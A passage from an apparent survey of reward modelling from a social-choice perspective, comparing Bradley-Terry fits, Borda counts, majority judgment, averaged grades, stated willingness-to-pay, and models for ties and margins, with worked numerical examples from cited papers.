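In the example with 23 voters, a Bradley-Terry fit would have given the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds generally for comparisons from mixed raters, if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each output any score. The Borda count is then the average chance that an output beats another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* has a short proof. When the loss is minimized, each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the output's reward, so an output that wins more often must have a higher reward.

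*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the problem using an example in which five people choose between colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But if everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. A Bradley-Terry fit scores red about 0.3 higher than blue and predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although 60% of the group prefer blue.

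Red wins only because green is present, even though all five people prefer red to green. Majority judgment avoids this dependence on other options as long as raters don't change their grades. In reward data, the extra options may be near-copies of one answer, since language models produce many paraphrases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a weighted loss that makes near-copies count roughly as one output. This works, but the developer must choose how to measure the distance between two answers.

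The Borda count also rewards misreporting. Suppose the two supporters of red actually like blue second best. If they reported this, blue would win eight to seven. By claiming to prefer green to blue, they make red win seven to six.

Failing to follow the majority is a weaker objection, at least when supporters of majority judgment raise it, because their own rule can also reject an output that most raters prefer, as it did with X and Y. The Borda count also has the advantage of favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, although critics say this makes the winners bland.

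A majority can also be wrong to ignore a minority's needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of 80% of users and 10 points to each of the other 20%. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but a response that includes it loses the comparison by 80 to 20.

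Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average values. They also prove that the fit does recover it when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The departures in the Pell Grant case are far from meeting these conditions. Majority judgment wouldn't help the low-income students either, because the 80% would determine the median grade.

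The loss in average value depends partly on which outputs are compared. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF can produce a policy that is nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the outputs in the training data are distributed like those of the policy before RLHF. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. So disagreement alone is not a reason to give up on comparisons.

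### Reversing a unanimous preference

When the Bradley-Terry model can score each output independently, it at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail when the reward has to be computed from shared features.

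They assume that each output is a list of known features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater also has a personal weighted sum and uses it to rank all the outputs, so no data are missing. The authors then test two conditions, or axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one output to another, the learned reward must do so too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, the learned reward must produce it.

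The Bradley-Terry model fails both, as does any rule that minimises one of the usual convex losses, including the hinge loss common in machine learning.

The proof starts with three outputs, A, B and C, on which two groups of raters have opposite preferences. It then adds a near-copy of each. In the following version, two thirds of the raters belong to group 1, which values the sum of the two features. Group 2 cares only that the first feature is low.

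| Output | Features | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| A2 | 1.99, 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| B2 | 0.99, 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.01, 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C, but C gets the higher reward. The best weights are about 0.46 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second, because these suit the large, disputed differences between A, B and C. C2 and C are so similar that ordering them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The reward also violates majority consistency, because it doesn't reproduce the ranking shared by two thirds of the raters. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the original proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but the theorem still holds once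 it is corrected.

A difference of 0.004 among the outputs that raters saw would barely affect a policy, but a reward model also scores outputs that nobody has judged, and its error there can be large. For example, group 1 values a new output with features −2 and 3 at 1, and group 2 values it at 2. Both groups prefer it to C, but its reward is about −0.87.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers.

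Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if at least two raters have different preferences and the feature differences between compared outputs are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. An even spread isn't enough if the sizes vary. A developer can equalise the sizes by rescaling, but may need to reweight the comparisons or buy more of them to even out the directions.

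Majority consistency can fail even with these ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If 51% of raters want one thing and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, and to reverse if 2% change their minds, even though a compromise may be better.

Unanimity is harder to dismiss, but it is rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Violations do occur with real raters. On a dataset that records each person's judgments, Nasipuri and colleagues fitted a linear reward that penalises violations directly. It broke unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry reward, which is a useful improvement but doesn't show that ordinary reward models are broken.

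### One rater per comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's success, despite its failure to satisfy such basic axioms, to the fact that developers usually have only one person judge each comparison. The paper assumes that every pair of outputs is judged exactly once, by one rater. Each pair then has a clear winner, and the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by how many of these contests they win. This ranking method, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks an output first if it beats every other one.

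The assumption of one rater per comparison is realistic. The rest is much less so:

- **Every pair must be compared.** Twenty outputs need 190 comparisons, whereas reward data with one comparison per output would contain ten.
- **The reward model must be able to give each output any score.** Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the result relies on this, so it doesn't answer the theorem about rewards computed from shared features.
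- **The fit must be finite.** An output that beats every other one has never lost, so Ford's condition fails exactly where the theorem promises to put that output first. Regularisation solves this problem without changing the order.

The word "majority" also changes meaning when each pair has only one rater, because the majority is then whatever that rater said. In the colour example, 60% of people prefer blue to red and 60% prefer blue to green. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, blue wins both its contests only 36% of the time. Red wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and the other 24% of cases produce a cycle. The fit therefore usually doesn't match what most people prefer, even though it is consistent with the majority of the labels.

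Disagreement also persists in a large dataset. A reward model learns from many similar comparisons, each judged by a different person. If 60% of them favour one kind of answer, the model is fitted to a 60% win rate, much as it would be if many people had judged the same pair, so the Borda count applies again. The theorem therefore seems a poor explanation of why RLHF works, and Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with the axioms "largely incidental".

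Their proposed modification is more convincing. Several raters judge each pair, and the developer replaces their answers with the majority verdict, then fits the Bradley-Terry model to those verdicts. Blue would now win the colour example. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers already take majority votes this way. But the method requires several judgments per pair, and it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one.

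Majority verdicts can also form cycles, and then no reward can agree with all of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

Ge and colleagues prove that, with shared features, a linear reward fitted to majority verdicts satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but that no rule using those verdicts alone can guarantee unanimity. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the output with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could rank there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires the developer to know, for every pair of outputs, which one the majority prefers and whether anyone disagrees. With partial data, the developer has to estimate both from a sample.

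## The case for averaging grades and measuring strength of preference

Supporters of the third approach want the reward to reflect how much outputs differ in value, which neither a pairwise comparison nor a median fully records.

*ResponseRank* gives an example of why strength of preference matters even when only one person's preferences are involved. An AI system can take a safe action with a mediocre result, or a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the risky action succeeds 95% of the time, and success is worth 1 more than the mediocre result. If catastrophe is worth 10 less than the mediocre result, the risky action is better by 0.45 on average. If catastrophe is worth 100 less, the risky action is worse by about 4. The person ranks the three results in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone can't show which action is better.

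### Trade-offs between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes a similar argument about choosing between whole models. In its example, two models answer three prompts. On the first, model B makes a dangerous medical error that model A avoids. B has better style on the other two, so it wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better.

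They prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always select the best available model, however many comparisons it gets. In the proof, one model is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so the algorithm gives both the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

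The theorem is about a single developer's preference. Whitfill and Slocum say they are not trying to combine the preferences of a group, so the result would hold even if raters never disagreed.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one output over another doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the win rates are the same even though the medical choice matters much more. This seems right, and it answers the objection that the Bradley-Terry model already infers the size of a preference from win rates. More data wouldn't help, because a win rate measures how consistently people prefer an output, not how strongly.

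Training makes such trade-offs in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while they trained a model on comparisons. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Grades only partly solve the problem. On a scale from Poor to Excellent, correcting a dangerous answer can gain at most three steps, while four small improvements from Good to Excellent gain one step each, or four in total. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary numbered rating scales because the numbers don't measure amounts. An answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

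### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their alternative comes from experimental economics. A labeller picks the better of two responses and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Nobody has to pay, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. For some of the data, labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

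The reward model then learns to match the gap between two rewards to the stated amount w by minimising (r(better) − r(worse) − w)². If the current gap is 2, an amount of 5 widens it and an amount of 0.5 narrows it. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a win for the better output would widen the gap in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the developer's preferred model if the data cover every prompt and response and the amounts measure value accurately.

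Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgments on pairs from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They estimated, without measuring it, that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. One labeller valued a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 more than a response containing only a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than another accurate one.

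Labellers may use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops a labeller who writes large numbers everywhere from dominating the data, but it also erases any real difference in how much labellers care overall. Each training pair had only one labeller, and in a small separate check the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. They earned bonuses for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

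### How much the strength labels helped

Whitfill and Slocum tested the amounts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each output, and the researchers' version of DPO fits the differences between these rewards to the stated amounts.

On pairs held out from training, this version predicted the amounts with a 55.92% lower mean squared error than ordinary DPO, so the amounts contain information that a model can learn. But ordinary DPO was at a disadvantage because it was not trained on the amounts.

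In a more direct test, labellers chose which of two whole models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each in full. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. This is the best evidence for the approach, but the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

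They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the true values. Training on the exact gaps between those values gave a policy with 50% more reward than training on the choices alone, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The simulation shows how much strength labels could help if they contained no error.

With the human labels, the gains were smaller:

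| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts does worse on style and better on substance, which fits the theory. But both models are close to 50% on the first measure, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises departures from the original policy. With a weaker penalty, the first measure was 50% for the model trained on choices and 65% for the model trained on amounts, while with a stronger penalty it was 34% for both.

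Cruder strength labels have helped a little. Wang and colleagues gained about one point on RewardBench by giving strong preferences more weight. *ResponseRank* used a dataset in which raters marked each preference as slight or clear, and trained reward models to give larger gaps to the clear ones. This added 0.6 points on a later version of RewardBench, which could easily be chance. Measuring strength by the agreement among four raters instead added 3 points. However, everyone may agree about something trivial, which is the weakness Whitfill and Slocum identify in win rates.

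Strength labels may also help identify reliable comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgments after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Using the labels this way helps a developer decide which judgments to trust, but it doesn't measure how much better the preferred response is.

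### One policy for people who disagree

When raters have different values, the developer also has to decide how to combine those values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward.

Comparisons determine a person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 3 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, so they argue that it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards meets this requirement. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

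In this example, the second rater's rewards for outputs G and H both rise by 3:

| Output | Three raters' rewards | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, before | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| H, before | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| G, after | 4, 4, 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| H, after | 2, 5, 0 | 2 | 2.33 |

H has the higher median the first time and G the second, while G's mean is 0.67 higher both times. This rules out taking the median of rewards inferred from comparisons. It doesn't rule out taking the median of grades if Good means the same thing to everyone, because then no arbitrary constant can be added to a rater's grades. But if the second rater has only become more generous, the example shows that generosity can change which output has the higher median. The difference between the means stays the same, provided every rater grades both outputs and the generosity adds the same amount to each.

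Laslier gives a related reason to add rewards together. People who are indifferent between two options arguably shouldn't affect the choice between them. He cites theorems showing that, with at least three options, this requirement leads to rules that add up numerical values, or in an extreme case to judging each option by the person least satisfied with it. Majority judgment fails the requirement, as his restaurant example showed.

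Averaging can favour outputs that divide people. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the opposite tastes, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But under the Bradley-Terry model of choice, medium summaries come first, winning 50.3% of their comparisons, and they also have the highest median. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, though someone who wants every reader to get at least something useful might call it a good compromise. Shirali and colleagues say the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

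Comparisons can hide large differences in average value. Suppose 20% of people value one output at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first output is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. If the chance of each choice is a logistic function of five times the difference in value, the minority chooses the first output 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, it wins half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other outputs, so each of those also wins half its comparisons, and the data don't show that any output is better.

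This example follows a construction in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). The paper proves that with choices this sharp, one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value. It calls this loss distortion. The loss remains even with unlimited comparisons, so missing judgments don't cause it.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough in general to learn the average reward, extending the result by Siththaranjan and colleagues to a wide class of models of choice. A developer who knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person can make an approximate correction, because those pairs show how much people differ in the strength of their preferences. An exact method exists if every type of user judges every pair. But if there are more than three types, any exact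 method that trains the policy directly in the usual way must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data but costs more, and the developer must decide how to put the models' scores on a common scale. Grades or amounts provide some of the missing information directly, if raters use them in comparable ways.

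### One set of grades under three rules

Suppose five raters grade two new outputs, X and Y, as Poor (1), Fair (2), Good (3) or Excellent (4). All five grade X Good. Three grade Y Excellent, but the other two grade it Poor because they notice a dangerous error.

| Output | Grades | Raters who prefer it | Majority grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Good, Good, Good, Good, Good | 2 | Good | 3.0 |
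| Y | Excellent, Excellent, Excellent, Poor, Poor | 3 | Excellent | 2.8 |

Y wins under the pairwise vote and majority judgment, while X wins under the mean. The mean is better here because the two low grades reflect a serious fault in Y. If the raters were judging a poem and two of them only disliked its style, the case for X would be weaker.

Averaging grades doesn't reliably catch errors, though. If only one rater noticed the danger, Y would average 3.4 and win under all three rules. Stated amounts could still prevent this, because they let that rater express a stronger preference than a four-word scale allows. If four raters said that Y was worth 1 more than X, and the fifth said that avoiding the error was worth 50, X would win by an average of 9.2.

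### Arbitrary numbers and exaggeration

Defenders of majority judgment object that the mean depends on numbers the raters never chose. If the developer codes Excellent as 5 instead of 4, Y's mean rises to 3.4 and Y beats X, even though the raters gave the same grades and the order of the grades on the scale hasn't changed.

Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge : Don't Vote!*, argue that averages are meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are equally significant. In the decathlon, cutting a 100-metre time from 12 seconds to 11 earns 210 extra points, and cutting it from 11 to 10 earns 235, because the second improvement is harder. They propose that intervals of equal length should contain equal shares of the performances. Denmark's passing grades (2, 4, 7, 10 and 12) fit this rule if 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of passing students receive them. Balinski and Laraki prove that for some distributions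 no set of numbers fits, and conclude that it is best to avoid averages.

The objection to arbitrary coding is sound, but their test seems wrong for a reward. It measures how rare a performance is, while the developer needs to know how much better one output is for the person using it. A common correction may be worth far more to that person than a rare flourish. Willingness to pay is a direct measure of value, so it avoids the coding problem, but it relies on people being able to put a number on an improvement.

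The other objection is that averaging rewards exaggeration. Balinski and Laraki examine the scores that nine judges gave six leading skaters at a 2001 championship. By changing only her own scores, one judge could have moved Takeshi Honda from fifth place to third and made the final order match hers. Each of the other judges could have done the same for their preferred order. The skaters from third to fifth were only 0.09 points apart on a 12-point scale, so the order was easy to change.

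One of the three raters who prefer Y can just as easily reverse the result between X and Y by reporting Poor for X instead of Good. The mean for X drops from 3.0 to 2.6, and Y wins. Under majority judgment, the two raters who prefer X can't reverse the result by misreporting, even together. They have already given Y the lowest grade, and if both raise X to Excellent, its majority grade is still Good. The median's resistance to exaggeration is a benefit, but here it prevents the two raters who noticed that Y is dangerous from changing the result.

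If all five raters exaggerate, the three who prefer Y give it Excellent and X Poor, and the other two do the reverse. Y then wins by 2.8 to 2.2. With two outputs, averaging fully exaggerated grades always gives the same winner as a pairwise vote, so a developer who averages risks losing the information about strength of preference but does no worse than with forced choices. The greater danger is that only some raters exaggerate, because their grades then affect the result more than those of honest raters.

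Raters can exaggerate stated amounts more than grades because amounts have no maximum. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation removes the advantage of inflating every number, but a rater can still inflate a few and leave the rest small. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget, which would require raters to state smaller amounts for some improvements if they want to state larger ones for others. Paid labellers may have little reason to promote a particular output, but users who know their feedback will shape a model they rely on could have a strong one.

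## What a forced choice leaves out, and whether it can be put back

Asking raters how much better one output is than the other adds a second question to every comparison. Developers can also keep the comparison and either give raters more answers to choose from or try to infer the missing information when they fit the reward model. Whether either approach works depends on what information is missing.

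### Four things a rater cannot report

A rater who may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that:

- the outputs are equally good;
- both outputs are bad;
- they cannot judge, for instance because they can't follow the proof that each output gives;
- A is far better than B, or only slightly better.

The first two cases are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, users can also vote "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of the votes it studies were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". A forced choice would have turned more than a third of those votes into preferences that the users didn't express.

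Suppose a rater would grade both outputs for one prompt Poor and both outputs for another prompt Excellent. For each prompt, the rater picks at random if forced to choose, or answers "equal" if ties are allowed. Either way, the two prompts give the same comparison data, and rewards of −5 and −5 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 5 and 5.

Losing this information is harmless for best-of-n selection and penalised training, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the result of either. It matters when a developer pools outputs from different prompts, or wants the system to decline whenever even its best answer is poor.

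"Cannot judge" describes the rater more than the outputs. If a rater gives this answer for two proofs and the developer counts it as a tie, fitting the reward model pushes their rewards closer together, even though a mathematician might find the proofs very different. The missing judgment can't be calculated, so the remedy is to record "cannot judge" as a separate label and ask another rater. The instructions for raters in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, include the labels "Both good", "Both bad" and "Incomprehensible prompt".

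### How raters break a tie

If raters find two outputs equal and choose at random, a forced choice only adds noise. Ten such raters will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a 7 to 3 split implies a reward gap of 0.85 between outputs that deserve the same reward. A reward model trained on many pairs mostly averages these errors out, because random choices don't consistently favour any feature of the text.

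The errors don't average out if undecided raters use a shared rule, such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left. Suppose 70% of them pick the longer one. On pairs of equal quality, the Bradley-Terry fit then gives the longer output a reward 0.85 higher, even if the raters barely care about length. More data only makes this estimate more precise.

*RSI Arena* (2026) finds that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and estimates the effect of style separately when rating AI models. This correction can't distinguish between a rater who values detail and one who used length to settle a tie.

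Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people which of two lights is brighter. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that biased guessing makes it impossible to separate what people perceive from how they decide. They expect that allowing a third answer, "undecided", would solve this.

Forcing a choice can also be useful, because some undecided raters may have a slight preference that they would report only if they had to. The instructions for Aya tell raters to use tie labels sparingly, presumably for this reason. How a developer should count ties also depends on what undecided raters would do if they had to choose.

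### Counting sixty ties

Suppose 100 raters compare outputs A and B. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B and sixty call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 30 to 10 and the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, A wins 60 to 40 and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Penalised training with τ set to 1 then multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 3 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second.

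The result of a forced choice depends on how the sixty undecided raters choose. If they flip coins, A wins by about 60 to 40. If 80% of them pick B because it is longer, B wins by 58 to 42, although three times as many raters really preferred A.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured ties between AI models on Chatbot Arena, using pairs of models with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. The median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in which the winner took at most 60% of the votes that weren't ties. Lee then recalculated the winners' margins with three ways of coding ties. The table shows the 10th percentile, which represents the closer contests:

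| Coding of ties | Winner's share above 50% | Judgments needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote to each side | 10.5 points | 300 |
| All counted against the same side | 9.3 points | 385 |

Lee's own approximation, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, gives about a fifth fewer judgments in each row, but the relative increase is the same. Dropping ties makes differences look larger and easier to detect, most of all when the models are closest.

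Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a draw means two models are equal. They examined three Arena datasets in which 30 to 40% of votes were draws. This rate is higher than Lee's, perhaps because they also counted "both are bad" votes as draws. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by roughly 1 to 3%, while ignoring as many randomly chosen votes made no difference. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Unlike Lee, they found little connection between draws and how close the models' ratings were.

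This is a reason to ignore ties when rating whole models, but not when training a reward model, which scores individual outputs. A strong model and a weak one can both answer correctly that Paris is the capital of France, and those two outputs are equally good even though the models aren't.

Better treatment of ties mostly changes the gaps between models' scores. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted a corrected model to 1.8 million Arena votes. It predicted new votes better than Bradley-Terry, mainly because it modelled ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed.

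### Giving ties a probability of their own

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties since the 1960s. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, sets out a version that Davidson published in 1970. The chances of the three answers are in these proportions:

- A wins: exp(r(A))
- B wins: exp(r(B))
- tie: ν × exp((r(A) + r(B))/2)

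The parameter ν controls how common ties are. For a given ν, ties are most likely when the rewards are equal. The odds of A winning rather than B are exp(gap), whatever the tie rate. In the example those odds are 3 to 1, which makes the gap ln 3, and ν is about 3.5.

This matches the result of dropping the ties only because ν is fitted to this pair alone. A developer would normally fit one ν to all the data. If ties are rarer in other pairs and the fitted ν is 1, the sixty ties count as evidence that A and B are close, and the gap falls to 0.61.

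Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that raters report a preference only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold t. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives the formulas, in which σ(x) stands for the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

P(A wins) = σ(gap − t)

P(A wins or ties) = σ(gap + t)

In the example these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, which gives a gap of 0.67 and a threshold of 1.52. Each method of counting implies a different answer to what the sixty tied raters would have done under a forced choice:

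| Treatment of ties | Gap | Share choosing A if everyone had to choose | Implied split of the 60 tied raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, or Davidson with ν fitted to this pair | 1.10 | 75% | 45 to 15 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.67 | 66% | 36 to 24 |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 60% | 30 to 30 |

A developer could test this by asking some raters who report a tie to choose anyway, while balancing the length and position of the outputs. The result would be a better basis for picking a formula than habit.

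A single tie parameter may also be too few. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that a Rao-Kupper model with a single threshold predicts wins on Chatbot Arena reasonably well but ties less accurately. A version that lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots fits both wins and ties closely.

In reward modelling, the main benefit of training on ties is that tied outputs get similar scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, reports that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable score gaps between tied outputs. A tie-aware loss brings these gaps close to zero while keeping large gaps where one output clearly wins. Real tie labels have been scarce, however. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a tie-aware loss but lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation.

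### Turning "slightly better" into a probability

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that tie-aware models add a parameter to tune and predict something a reward model doesn't need, namely how often raters will tie. They prefer to give each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "B is better". If the number is z, the loss is

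−z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap)

When z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When z is 0.5, the loss counts a tie as half a win for each side and is smallest when the gap is zero. When z is 0.75, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.10, so a single "slightly better" has a finite target, unlike an ordinary win.

The method requires unbiased labels, meaning that for each pair, the average of the raters' numbers equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% prefer A, for instance, the labels would be unbiased if 60% of raters answered "A is better" (1) and 40% answered "same" (0.5), because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that under this condition, finer labels lead to the same reward as binary ones given unlimited data, and reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise in a limited sample.

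The condition is doubtful when raters use the words in their ordinary sense. Suppose everyone finds A "slightly better", which counts as 0.75. Their average is 0.75, but 100% of them prefer A. Liu, Pan and colleagues would therefore tell raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A. This makes the numbers consistent, but raters then predict how many people would prefer A instead of reporting how much better A is.

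In their experiments, a large reward model supplied the population shares and the researchers sampled labels that met the condition. They trained two small models on each type of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact population share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
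| Two levels (forced choice) | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from allowing "same" as an answer. On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were below one percentage point. The researchers also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs at 32,768. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised Gemma's score from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged. Larger shares had mixed effects. Training only on ties failed completely, because a reward model can fit them by giving every output the same score.

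These results show that finer labels help when they are unbiased. They don't show that people's labels are.

### Margins

Developers often record how strongly a rater prefers one output to another, then discard that information. Lambert describes the most common practice as reducing such data to a chosen and a rejected output. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four degrees of preference, but that Meta treated the top two as the same and discarded comparisons rated at either of the other two.

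For Llama 2, Meta had used the degrees to set a margin m, with the loss

−log σ(gap − m)

One version set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the current gap is 2, a win with no margin adds 0.13 to the loss, while a "significantly better" win adds 1.31 and so pushes the gap wider much more strongly. But the margin doesn't narrow gaps that are too large. For a "slightly better" win, the loss is still lower at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 2. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

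The developer also guesses the size of each margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still spaces its margins equally by default, which assumes that the raters' words are equally far apart, as does coding grades as evenly spaced numbers and averaging them.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the guess by adding another comparison, of which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap in the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. This is attractive because it recovers how strong a preference is without a rating scale. If the two preferences concern different prompts, the answer could show that avoiding a medical error matters more than improving style.

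Another source of margins is agreement between raters. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, collect n judgments on each pair and set

m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

An even split gives a margin of 0, a vote of 8 to 2 gives 0.6 and a unanimous vote gives 1. Collecting the votes from people would have cost too much, so a language model supplied ten votes per pair. For the 150 pairs in the test set, three people estimated how ten others would vote. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with one correct answer.

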